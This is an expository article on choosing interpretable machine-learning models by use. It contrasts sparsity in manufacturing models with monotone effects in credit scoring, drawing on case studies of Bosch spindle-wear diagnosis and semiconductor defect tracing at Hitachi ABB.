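# Weighting interpretability criteria by use: sparsity in manufacturing models and monotone effects in credit scoring

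## Interpretable models and the properties that make them readable

A predictive model takes the recorded facts of a case and estimates something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a machine part has worn out. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model gets from the facts to the estimate. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present the model in terms a human can understand.

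A model can be interpretable in several ways. It may be sparse, using only a few of the available measurements. It may also be monotone, meaning that increasing a given measurement can move the estimate in only one direction, so a worse payment record never helps an applicant. Sparsity tends to matter most in factories that record hundreds of measurements, while people expect monotone effects in lending. Anyone choosing a model therefore needs to know how much each property matters for the intended use and be able to justify that judgment.

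### Tables, features and feature effects

Tabular data have one row per case and one column per thing recorded. A bank's table might have a row for each loan and columns for income, debt and missed payments. A factory's might have a row for each finished part and columns for temperature, pressure and vibration. Each column used in the model is a feature. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add the condition that every feature should be meaningful on its own, which distinguishes tables from photographs, where a single pixel means nothing. Income is meaningful to almost any reader, but a vibration reading at one frequency is meaningful only to someone who knows the machine.

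A feature effect is how the prediction changes as one feature changes. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021), written at the bank Wells Fargo, bases its account of interpretability on this idea. If each feature acts on the prediction independently, its effect can be plotted as a line or a curve. But features often act jointly. For example, a large debt may matter more when income is low. Plotting the joint effect of two features requires a surface or a heat map, and there is no good way to plot the joint effect of three or more.

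### Model types

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, logistic regression passes that sum through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* reports that FICO, the American credit-score company, trains credit models using logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The paper also warns against trusting coefficients too readily. For example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

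A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the vibration is above a certain level and, if so, whether the bearing is hotter than 70 degrees. Every route through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes each route as a coherent sequence of decisions, which a reader can follow. Following one route is much easier than understanding a large tree as a whole. Sudjianto and Zhang give decision trees four stars out of four for explaining a single case and two and a half for explaining the model's overall behaviour.

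An additive model keeps the sum of the linear model but replaces each coefficient with a curve. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes it as

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is the curve for one feature, and g converts the prediction y to a scale on which the terms can sensibly be added (for a probability, the logarithm of the odds). In Koike's example of disease risk, blood pressure yields one score, body-mass index yields another, and the total gives the risk. A person can read the whole model by looking at m plots. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, and each pair gives the reader a surface to examine as well.

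Gradient boosting, the method used by the popular programs XGBoost and CatBoost, builds many small trees one after another and sums their predictions. Suppose the first tree predicts 40 micrometres of wear for a part that has worn by 50. The next tree trains on the remaining error of 10 and might add 6, which leaves 4 for later trees. A person can read each small tree but not the sum of several hundred, because the prediction emerges from the interaction of many trees, according to *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025).

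### Accuracy, and how lenders measure it

People use sums of decision trees, despite their being unreadable, because they predict well. Credit researchers usually measure predictive performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, two defaulters and three non-defaulters form six pairs, so a model that ranks five of them correctly has an AUC of about 0.83.

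*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of default data. In an experiment that fixed the default rate at 15% across six of the sets, logistic regression averaged 0.716, CatBoost 0.770 and TabPFN-3 0.783. TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that has been trained in advance on a vast number of tables and takes the user's own table as input with no further training. Its developer, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that such models are now the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. But on the 142 datasets of *Beyond IID* (2026), boosted trees and other conventional models still led on very large tables and on tasks such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data. Prior Labs' newer model has since narrowed that gap.

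AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. TabPFN-3 ranked them best in the credit comparison, but it underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression's estimates of that rate were almost exactly right.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the gap is often negligible on tabular data with meaningful features, and that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset overlooks the gains from improving the data. On a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, while interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought significant gains. The gap of 0.054 between logistic regression and CatBoost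 is well above negligible, but logistic regression is also among the simplest readable models.

### Post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's behaviour computed after training, gives people something to read without replacing the boosted trees. The best-known method, SHAP, takes the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. For a refused applicant, it might attribute most of the extra predicted risk to missed payments and a little to a short credit history.

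The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the model. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) measured the mismatch by running explanation methods on a readable model whose true ranking of features was known. A general-purpose version of SHAP reached a rank agreement of 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, where 1 means an identical order. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case, stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. Only about six of the ten features it ranked strongest were in the true top ten.

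For sums of trees, a faster version called TreeSHAP gives exact values with no sampling error, but it is still unclear what the values mean. Credit features such as age, tenure and account balance are correlated, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that two accepted definitions of a SHAP value can then give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which a relevant feature gets a value of zero while irrelevant features get nonzero values. Those models were built to show that this can happen, so they don't show how often it happens in practice. An additive model avoids these problems because the scores a reader sees are the numbers the model adds up.

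### Five properties

Sudjianto and Zhang list the properties below among the constraints that make a model readable. The examples are illustrations.

| Property | Meaning | In a loan model | In a machine model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | The model uses only a few of the available features | Five of the bank's 80 columns enter the score | Three of 300 sensor signals enter the wear estimate |
| Additivity | The prediction is a sum of separate feature effects | A missed payment adds the same amount at any income | A hot bearing adds the same amount at any speed |
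| Linearity | Equal steps in a feature change the prediction equally | The sixth missed payment adds as much as the second | Every extra degree adds the same predicted wear |
| Smoothness | The effect has no jumps or jagged stretches | Ten dollars more income barely moves the score | The estimate does not leap between 70.1 and 70.2 degrees |
| Monotone effect | The effect never reverses direction | Another missed payment never lowers the predicted risk | More hours of use never lower the predicted wear |

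Smoothness gets the least attention of the five properties, but a model can be hard to read without it. Koike complains that standard methods for fitting additive models with pairs of features produce surfaces so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what is known about the process, even though the model is open to inspection.

Sparsity and monotone effects are independent properties, as two examples show. A model of a factory oven might compute a defect score as |temperature − 180| / 10 + humidity / 20. It has only two features and anyone can work it out by hand, but the effect of temperature is not monotone, because the temperature term falls from 2 at 160 degrees to 0 at 180, then rises back to 2 at 200. Forcing this effect to be monotone would make the model inaccurate, since an oven can be too cold or too hot. A lender's model might count fifty kinds of late payment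 and add 0.1 to the risk score for each one. Its effects are monotone, because a late payment never lowers the score, but nobody can keep fifty features in mind. Cutting the model to two features would discard most of the payment record.

Other pairs of properties do overlap. A linear effect is always monotone, though it may run in the wrong direction. Ustun and Rudin (2014) observe in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* that correlation between features often gives coefficients a sign that experts reject. A monotone constraint, imposed in training, prevents this by forcing a chosen feature to have a monotone effect in a stated direction. Boosted trees can satisfy such a constraint and still be neither sparse nor additive. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) accordingly measures sparsity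 and monotonicity separately.

### Why the same property matters more in one place than another

Rudin holds that interpretability is specific to a domain and that no all-purpose definition can exist. In this view, a model is interpretable if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject, and both the users and the knowledge vary by field. Rudin and colleagues compare this with accuracy, which researchers also measure differently for different tasks. They give the example of an image classifier, which nobody would find more readable just because it used only a few pixels.

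That example is of limited use for comparing factories and banks, because both work with tabular data. According to the same paper, sparsity is usually part of what makes a model interpretable for such data. Any difference between the two industries must therefore come from something narrower than the type of data.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that interpretability needs vary between applications, depending on whether the reader wants the general pattern or the reason for one decision, how much time the reader has, and what the reader already knows. They present these as hypotheses and propose experiments with people to test them. Ustun and Rudin cite field studies that provide some support, since these often found different kinds of model "most" interpretable in different domains, for different reasons. Five considerations seem to matter most for factories and lenders.

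How much sparsity helps depends first on the number of features. Ustun and Rudin cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. A table with ten columns is already close to that limit, so sparsity adds little. Koike describes a production line with hundreds of recorded signals, where practitioners have to find the few that drive an outcome and share them quickly with experts. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) recommends sparsity for problems with very many features when the goal is to pick out the key ones for further analysis.

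A monotone constraint makes sense only if someone knows the right direction of the effect beforehand, as people usually do in lending. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) gives the example that the probability of default should rise with the number of past-due payments. The constraint also protects a kind of fairness between applicants. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) illustrates this with a monotone model that uses only exam scores, under which B cannot get the place if A scored higher. For the two-hundredth sensor on a production line, engineers may not know which direction to expect, and a constraint would only build a guess into the model.

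Readers also differ in how much time they can spend understanding a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of an operator who has to understand a warning while the plant is running and someone checking a model for discrimination who may be willing to spend hours on it. They also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, so fewer features may not always suit an engineer better.

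The choice of criterion also depends on what the reader does with the model. A process engineer looking for a fault needs a short list of features, which they can check at the machine. A loan officer has to justify a refusal to the applicant, and would find it very hard to defend a model in which a better payment record raised the predicted risk, however few features it had. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a credit model whose designers deliberately did not aim for overall sparsity.

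The last consideration is whether a law applies. For example, a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant either the principal reasons or that they have a right to ask for them.

Lenders and manufacturers also cannot avoid these questions by choosing the readable model that generally predicts best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It found a fairly stable ranking of methods for regression but none for classification, which includes predicting both loan defaults and manufacturing defects. The characteristics of a dataset did not reliably show which method would classify best.

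People choosing a model can treat a preferred property as a requirement or give it a weight. A requirement is a condition that a model must meet before its other merits are considered, as when a lender rejects any model in which a missed payment can lower the predicted risk. A weight is a number that sets how much a gain on one criterion counts against a loss on another, as when an engineer will accept a 0.01 drop in AUC to remove twenty sensors.

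## Diagnosing worn machine spindles from 409 vibration measurements

A spindle is the rotating shaft in a machine tool that holds the cutter or the workpiece. It turns on bearings, and its vibration changes as the bearings wear. Replacing a spindle too early wastes some of its working life, but a factory that waits too long may produce defective parts. In *On a Method to Measure Supervised Multiclass Model's Interpretability*, Gauriat, Pencolé and colleagues (2024) trained a decision tree to estimate wear from vibration at the Bosch plant in Rodez, France. The tree uses only six of the 409 available measurements. The paper also proposes a way to score how interpretable such a model is.

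### From vibration to a table

The team mounted five spindles on a test bench, in a closed chamber that simulates working conditions. Oil ran through each spindle to cool it and lubricate the bearings. An accelerometer screwed to the front of the spindle, between its two bearings, recorded vertical vibration while the spindle turned at 9,000 revolutions per minute. Experts gave each spindle a wear class from 1 (new) to 5 (worn out and failing), with class 4 meaning that it is about to fail and needs replacing.

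A single point on a raw vibration signal doesn't mean much, so the team used a Fourier transform, which splits the signal into pure tones and gives the strength, or amplitude, of each one. Each row of the resulting table holds 409 amplitudes, for frequencies from 0 to 9,985 Hz (vibrations per second) in steps of about 24 Hz. The table has 4,720 rows, with just under 800 in each of the first four classes and 1,560 in class 5.

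### Following one recording through the tree

The tree has six questions and seven leaves. Each path to a leaf is a rule, and the table below lists all seven rules, numbered as in the paper.

| Rule | Amplitude at each frequency | Predicted class | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| r10 | 3,800 Hz above 186.2; 5,850 Hz above 213.8; 6,350 Hz above 7,711.4 | 1 | 793 |
| r4 | 3,800 Hz up to 186.2; 175 Hz above 277.9 | 2 | 791 |
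| r8 | 3,800 Hz up to 186.2; 175 Hz up to 277.9; 9,800 Hz above 363.6 | 3 | 770 |
| r9 | 3,800 Hz above 186.2; 5,850 Hz above 213.8; 6,350 Hz up to 7,711.4 | 3 | 28 |
| r11 | 3,800 Hz up to 186.2; 175 Hz up to 277.9; 9,800 Hz up to 363.6; 7,175 Hz up to 133.0 | 4 | 778 |
| r5 | 3,800 Hz above 186.2; 5,850 Hz up to 213.8 | 5 | 1,542 |
| r12 | As r11, but 7,175 Hz above 133.0 | 5 | 18 |

Suppose a new recording has an amplitude of 150 at 3,800 Hz, 200 at 175 Hz, 300 at 9,800 Hz and 100 at 7,175 Hz. The first amplitude is below 186.2, so the recording goes down the left side of the tree. The other three are also below their thresholds, which puts the spindle in class 4, so the operator should replace it. The remaining 405 amplitudes did not affect the result, and someone with a printed copy of the tree could have reached it without a computer.

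The tree is sparse, but its effects are not monotone. If the amplitude at 3,800 Hz rises past the threshold, the predicted class can rise to 5 or fall to 1, depending on the amplitudes at 5,850 and 6,350 Hz. Strong vibration at 3,800 Hz therefore occurs in both new and failing spindles in these data. A monotone constraint on that frequency would have ruled out this tree, and it is hard to see how an engineer would have chosen the constraint's direction.

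### Checking frequencies against the physics of bearings

Damage to a bearing tends to show up at frequencies that an engineer can calculate in advance. If the outer ring has a pit, every ball that rolls over it gives a small knock. For a bearing with n balls of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, the usual formula for the number of knocks per second, ignoring the angle of contact, is

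f = (n / 2) × s × (1 − d / D)

where s is the number of shaft revolutions per second. At 9,000 revolutions per minute, s is 150. A bearing with ten balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle, would knock 5 × 150 × 0.8 = 600 times a second. Similar formulas cover damage to the inner ring and to the balls.

A short list helps a maintenance operator mainly because someone who knows the machine can ask, for each frequency in a rule, whether anything in the bearing would cause vibration there. Checking six frequencies takes an afternoon, but nobody will check 409 whose influences all depend on one another. The check also suits maintenance technicians, who learn to reason about physical mechanisms. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes their distrust of opaque neural networks as legitimate caution, since such systems can make silent errors.

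Researchers have made this kind of comparison on other machines. *An Explainable Deep Learning-based Prognostic Model for Rotating Machinery* (2020) matched three peaks in a bearing's spectrum to known frequencies for the outer ring, inner ring and balls. In *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022), a post-hoc explanation of a vibration model picked out the outer-ring frequency when that ring was faulty, as an expert would. So a short list of frequencies doesn't have to come from a sparse model. Unlike a tree's own thresholds, though, a list computed after training may misrepresent the model.

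But Gauriat and colleagues do not report such a check for their own tree. They explain what each threshold implies about the wear class, but do not give a physical cause for any of the six frequencies. An operator could investigate why 3,800 Hz matters but might find no good reason.

### Scoring the rules

The scoring method applies to any model from which a full set of rules can be extracted. A rule is a yes-or-no test on some of the features, attached to one class. In a tree, every branching point and every leaf gives a rule, whose class is the most common among the recordings that reach that point or leaf. For example, r2 is the rule "3,800 Hz above 186.2, so class 5", and adding the condition on 5,850 Hz gives r5.

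The coverage of a rule is the set of recordings that pass its test. Its correct coverage is the part of that set that really belongs to the rule's class. The person choosing the model then sets two limits:

correct coverage / all recordings in the class ≥ τ

wrongly covered recordings / all covered recordings ≤ ε

The minimum coverage τ excludes rules that cover too little of a class, since these may reflect chance patterns in the data. The maximum error ε excludes rules that are wrong too often.

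Rule r2 covers 2,363 recordings, of which 1,542 belong to class 5. The class has 1,560 recordings, so the coverage rate is 1,542 / 1,560 = 98.85%. The other 821 recordings that r2 covers are errors, so the error rate is 821 / 2,363 = 34.74%. The rule counts only if ε is at least that high. Rule r5 adds one frequency, which excludes all 821 errors and none of the 1,542 correct recordings, so its error rate is zero.

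Changing the limits changes which rules count:

| τ | ε | Rules that count | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | r4, r5, r8, r10, r11 | One rule for each class |
| 97% | 0% | r4, r5, r10, r11 | Class 3 has no rule, because r8 covers 96.49% of it |
| 99% | 0% | r4, r10, r11 | Class 5 loses its rule too |
| 80% | 5% | The first five, plus r6 and r7 | Classes 1 and 4 each gain a rule with one condition fewer |
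| 1% | 0% | All seven leaves | r9 and r12 count, with 28 and 18 recordings |

The final score adds P, the largest number of rules allowed per class, and T, the share of each class that those rules must together cover correctly. The rules for a class may not overlap. A model is (T, P, τ, ε)-interpretable if every class has a set of rules that meets all four conditions. The Rodez tree is (96%, 1, 80%, 0%)-interpretable because each class has one error-free rule that covers at least 96% of it. Covering every recording requires two rules each for classes 3 and 5, and τ must be lowered to about 1% to include r12. The tree is therefore also (100%, 2, 1%, 0%)-interpretable.

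Both descriptions are true of the same tree, so the "score" is a statement with four parts. To rank two models, a plant would have to fix three of the numbers and compare the fourth, whereas a weighted sum of criteria would give a single figure. But the four-part version shows what the decision maker asked for.

It also penalises a tree that is too simple. Gauriat and colleagues imagine removing everything below the second question on the left side, leaving a rule for class 4 that uses just two frequencies. That rule would cover all 778 recordings in the class but also 788 from other classes, so ε would have to rise to 51%.

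However, none of the four numbers is a count of features. Gauriat and colleagues define interpretability as having few rules with few features in each, but P limits only the number of rules. A tree with few rules usually has few features in each, because each added condition narrows a rule's coverage, but other kinds of model can have one without the other.

### The neural additive model

The second model in the paper is a multiclass neural additive model, or MNAM. For each feature, a small neural network learns a separate curve for each class. The model adds the values from these curves to get a total for each class and predicts the class with the largest total. A final step turns the totals into probabilities.

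The same four authors had introduced the method in *Multi-class Neural Additive Models* (2024), where it detected gearbox wear more accurately than decision trees and other additive models. The scoring paper shows the curves for two features. For the kurtosis, or spikiness, of the signal at the frequency linked to ball damage, values up to 25 count towards "healthy", values from 25 to 32 towards "stage 1", and higher values towards "stage 2". The curves for the other feature, a peak at the inner-ring frequency, are flat, so a reader can ignore it.

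The MNAM example is not a direct comparison with the tree, because it has three wear classes instead of five and its features are statistics that engineers had already linked to bearing physics. Gauriat and colleagues explain how to turn the curves into rules but do not calculate a score.

Their basic rule for a class is that its total exceeds every other class's total. This gives one rule per class, and the rules never overlap. An accurate MNAM could therefore score extremely well with P = 1 even if each rule added up 409 curves, which no operator could follow. The authors suggest looking for narrower rules where some features make no difference, but the definition does not require them. A plant that wants sparsity would need to add a limit on features per rule.

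### Five spindles are very few

Gauriat and colleagues acknowledge that their data are limited. They call the tree unsatisfactory as a working model and attribute its excellent results to probable overfitting, meaning that it has learned chance patterns in the training data. They also calculate τ and ε on the recordings used to train the tree, so an error rate of zero is weak evidence that it would diagnose other spindles correctly.

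The more serious problem is that the data appear to include only one spindle for each of the five classes. If the class 2 spindle vibrated strongly at 175 Hz because of its mounting, the tree would treat that as a sign of class 2 wear. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading this can be in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, using bearings from Paderborn University. With frequency amplitudes as input, the same trained neural network had an average AUC of 1.00 on new recordings of bearings used in training and 0.61 on recordings of other bearings.

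Sparsity can partly protect against a model memorising individual parts. In a simulation by Vieira and colleagues, each bearing had its own identifying feature, and three other features indicated real faults. A tree limited to three levels could not memorise many bearings. Once the training data included at least four bearings, the tree did better on unseen ones than a logistic regression that could use every feature. But the Rodez tree had only five spindles to tell apart, and its six questions were more than enough to do that.

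The small number of spindles also weakens the claim that six frequencies suffice. Any tree needs at least four questions to separate five classes, and with only one spindle in each class it may not need many more, however complicated wear is. A tree for a whole factory would probably be larger, and it might use different frequencies, since vibration levels at neighbouring frequencies tend to rise and fall together, so one frequency can replace another.

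The additional recordings that Gauriat and colleagues call for would not solve this if they came from the same five spindles. The plant needs several spindles in each class and should calculate τ and ε on spindles left out of training.

Better input features may also help. When Vieira and colleagues gave their network the envelope spectrum, which brings out repeated knocks, its AUC on unseen bearings rose from 0.61 to 0.77. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) goes further and uses indicators that each correspond to a specific kind of bearing failure. An engineer might find ten such indicators easier to check than six unexplained frequencies.

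### Do operators want short rules?

Gauriat and colleagues did not test the tree or the score on operators. Evidence from other settings only partly supports the idea that shorter is better. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), people rating explanations of manufacturing models preferred a concise summary followed by optional detail. That supports showing operators something brief first, which is not quite the same as using a model with few features.

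Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, asked online workers which rule was more plausible in each of 158 pairs. People preferred the longer rules on two of the four datasets and had no clear preference on the others. The workers were members of the public judging subjects such as mushrooms and films, but the paper also cites a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. Spindle operators are also experts and might distrust a diagnosis based on two frequencies.

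In a further experiment, the workers saw both how often a rule was right and how many cases it covered, but their preferences depended only on how often it was right. A manager choosing τ and ε by instinct might likewise insist on a low ε and give little thought to τ. That would admit r12, which is never wrong but is based on only 18 recordings.

Understanding a model does not guarantee that people will catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they followed its advice no more closely than others did. In the first experiment, people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large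 errors on unusual apartments. That disadvantage essentially disappeared when the display pointed out what was unusual, and people who saw the workings corrected errors better when they had made their own estimate first. A plant could try both measures by flagging recordings unlike any in the training data and asking operators to judge the spindle before they see the tree's answer.

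## Tracing defects in semiconductor production

Factories make computer chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut up. *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of steps at 500 to 1,200, and a single processing chamber typically has more than a few hundred sensors. A chip may have gone wrong at any of these steps, whereas a worn spindle is one part of one machine. When chips start failing their final tests, engineers have to find the step responsible, and they can't investigate every sensor.

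In the best-documented success, engineers got their short list from a model trained on thousands of features. Researchers tried sparse models on the same data, but these missed one of the two main causes, even though tracing defects looks like the ideal case for a sparse model.

### Many measurements, few comparable wafers

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SECOM* (2008), a public dataset from a chip factory, has 591 features for 1,567 production units, of which 104 failed testing. Many of the values are missing.

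More recent data can be much harder to work with. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, studied a burst of defects at the Albany NanoTech factory in New York State. They had 23,498 measurements for only 572 wafers, and 94% of the values were missing. Measuring a wafer takes time and can destroy it, so factories measure only a sample at each step. As a result, almost every wafer is missing a different set of measurements. Engineers developing a new product also try many process settings at once, and there may be only one wafer for a given combination of settings and measurements.

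Wafers also travel through the factory in groups called lots. Wafers from one lot share most of their history, so 25 of them provide much less evidence than 25 unrelated wafers. For this reason, *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) keeps each lot within either the training data or the test data. Some production datasets are even smaller. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) had data from about fourteen fabrication runs. Collecting data for longer only partly helps because the process can gradually drift, which *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists among the main difficulties.

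With so many measurements, some will match the defect by chance. If none of the 23,498 measurements at Albany were related to the defect, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would still flag about 235 of them. Miyaguchi and colleagues trained a separate model on each measurement and found none that clearly pointed to the cause. Most measurements covered too few wafers to give a reliable result, and those that covered more wafers generally predicted the defect less well.

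### Ways to get a short list

The simplest way to narrow down the variables is to ask an expert. In the film deposition study, process experts picked 30 of more than 1,000 equipment variables before model training began. This works well when experts would suspect the cause, but it can't reveal a cause they have ruled out.

The lasso makes the selection during training. It fits a linear model by minimising

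(1 / 2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here n is the number of wafers, yᵢ is the outcome for wafer i, xᵢⱼ is its reading on sensor j, βⱼ is that sensor's coefficient and β₀ is the intercept. The first part measures the prediction error, and the second penalizes the size of the coefficients. The person fitting the model sets the penalty's strength, λ, usually by trying several values and checking the predictions on data left out of training.

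The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, which removes those sensors from the model. In the simplest case, where the sensors are uncorrelated and on a standard scale, the lasso moves the coefficient each sensor would have had without a penalty towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.3, a coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and a coefficient of 0.2 becomes 0. Ridge regression, which uses the penalty (λ / 2) Σⱼ βⱼ², would divide both by 1.3, so both sensors would stay in the model.

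Additive models can be sparse too. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, build each feature's curve from flat steps and minimise

prediction loss + λ₂ × (weighted sum of squared step heights) + λₛ × (number of steps)

A sensor whose curve has no steps has no effect and drops out.

Some instruments record an ordered series of values, such as the spectrum of light given off by the plasma in a chamber. Neighbouring values in a spectrum tend to be similar, so a selection method may return a scatter of isolated wavelengths that is hard to interpret. Espinel-Ríos and Duan (2026), in *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements*, select contiguous regions instead. They tested this on glucose solutions, using the electric current at 400 points of a voltage sweep.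 Each point gets the score

ρ² × ln(1 + R)

where ρ is the rank correlation between the current and the glucose concentration, and R is the variation in current between concentrations divided by the variation between repeat measurements. Peaks in the score mark candidate regions. The method then trains a model on every combination of regions and, among those with an error within 2.5% of the lowest, picks the one with the fewest points.

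For concentrations up to 75 grams per litre, this cut the 400 points to 42, and the typical error on unseen concentrations fell from 15.70 to 1.84 grams per litre. Over wider ranges, the method kept 11 to 22 points and reduced the error by at least 90%. These gains are partly due to a weak baseline. The full model had to estimate a separate scale for each of the 400 points, using recordings at only 25 concentrations in the first experiment. A better-regularised model would probably have overfitted less.

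In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026), which concerns machine tools, feature selection did not change the most important measure, the share of early wear detected. The model with 10 of the 84 features and the model with all 84 both detected 98.67%.

It is harder to judge selection on the SECOM data. The repository gives results for six simple methods that each pick 40 features. The best catches about 61 of the 104 failures but wrongly flags about 380 of the 1,463 good units. Ghahramani, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Approach for Feature Selection in Gentelligent Systems*, used an evolutionary search to cut nearly 600 features to 36 and reported an accuracy of 94.6%. Four other searches kept 42 to 52 features and scored between 91% and 93.7%. But 93.4% of the units passed, so if the test data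 had the same mix, a model that passed every unit would have beaten two of those four searches and tied with a third. The comparison also covers only selection methods, so it doesn't show whether selecting features worked better than using all of them.

The same search removed only 3 of the 41 features in data from a simulated chemical plant. This fits the idea that sparsity is less useful when a table starts with few features.

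These studies also differ in how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter list. Ghahramani and colleagues first found the Pareto set, the feature lists that could not be shortened without increasing the error. They then chose the most accurate list in that set, which gives no weight to sparsity at that stage. Espinel-Ríos and Duan would accept up to 2.5% more error to use fewer points, and anyone who prefers a different trade-off can change that limit.

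A model with few inputs can still depend on many sensors. *CLAIRE* (Ghahramani and Zhou, 2026) uses a neural network to compress the SECOM features into a smaller set of numbers, then classifies units from those numbers. Each number can depend on every sensor, so Ghahramani and Zhou still need SHAP to find out which sensors matter.

### The Hitachi ABB field study

Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, worked with a Hitachi ABB factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland, that makes high-power transistor chips. Production takes 200 processes. The factory measures quality only at the end, by testing each chip. The yield is the share that pass.

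The data covered 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 recorded parameters such as gas flow, layer thickness and the number of scratches. To keep the real yields secret, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best scored 100. The average was 82.1. Only one parameter, from process 25, had an absolute correlation with yield above 0.25.

The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees on 957 batches and kept 240 for testing. They then calculated SHAP values for all 3,614 parameters in each batch. To rank whole processes, they used two steps:

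importance of a parameter = average size of its SHAP value over all batches, ignoring the sign

importance of a process = sum of the importances of its parameters

They ignored the sign because a parameter that raises yield in some batches and lowers it in others would otherwise appear unimportant. For 159 of the 200 processes, the total was below 0.1 points of yield. Process 25, which implants impurities in the silicon, had the largest total, 4.18 points. Process 166, an etching step that removes material, was second with 2.30.

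The parameters of these two processes were measurements rather than settings, so engineers could not adjust them directly, but they could choose which machine ran each process. The researchers therefore added up each process's SHAP values for every batch and averaged the totals by machine.

| Process | Machine | Average effect on predicted yield |
|---|---|---|
| 25, implantation | QI613 | −13.40 |
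| 25, implantation | QI614 | −11.42 |
| 25, implantation | QI615 | +2.40 |
| 166, etching | QP211 | −0.86 |
| 166, etching | QP212 | +1.57 |
| 166, etching | QP232 | −12.54 |
| 166, etching | QP233 | −13.48 |

Hitachi ABB tested these results in an experiment on a new batch of 24 wafers. It split them into four groups of six and sent each group through a different pair of machines, with everything else the same. The rescaled yields were:

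| | Etching on QP233 | Etching on QP212 |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation on QI613 | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Implantation on QI615 | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Changing both machines raised the yield by 47.8 points, but this compares the worst machines with the best. The group with both changes had 21.7% less yield loss than the factory's historical average. That figure is more relevant to the business, although it comes from six wafers in one batch.

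Almost all of the gain came from the etching machine, even though the implantation process had ranked higher. The ranking reflects both how often the factory used each machine and how much damage that machine did, and batches had gone through the bad implantation machines more often. The two gains also can't simply be added together, because a chip that one machine has ruined stays ruined however well the other works.

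Company experts then suggested physical causes. The poor implantation machines tended to shed particles, and one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafer in four places.

Hitachi ABB later used the method on a different chip, where it pointed to two etching processes that the company's usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not picked out. After engineers acted on both, yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than it had been from February to June, though other changes in the factory may have contributed.

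### What a sparse model would have added or lost

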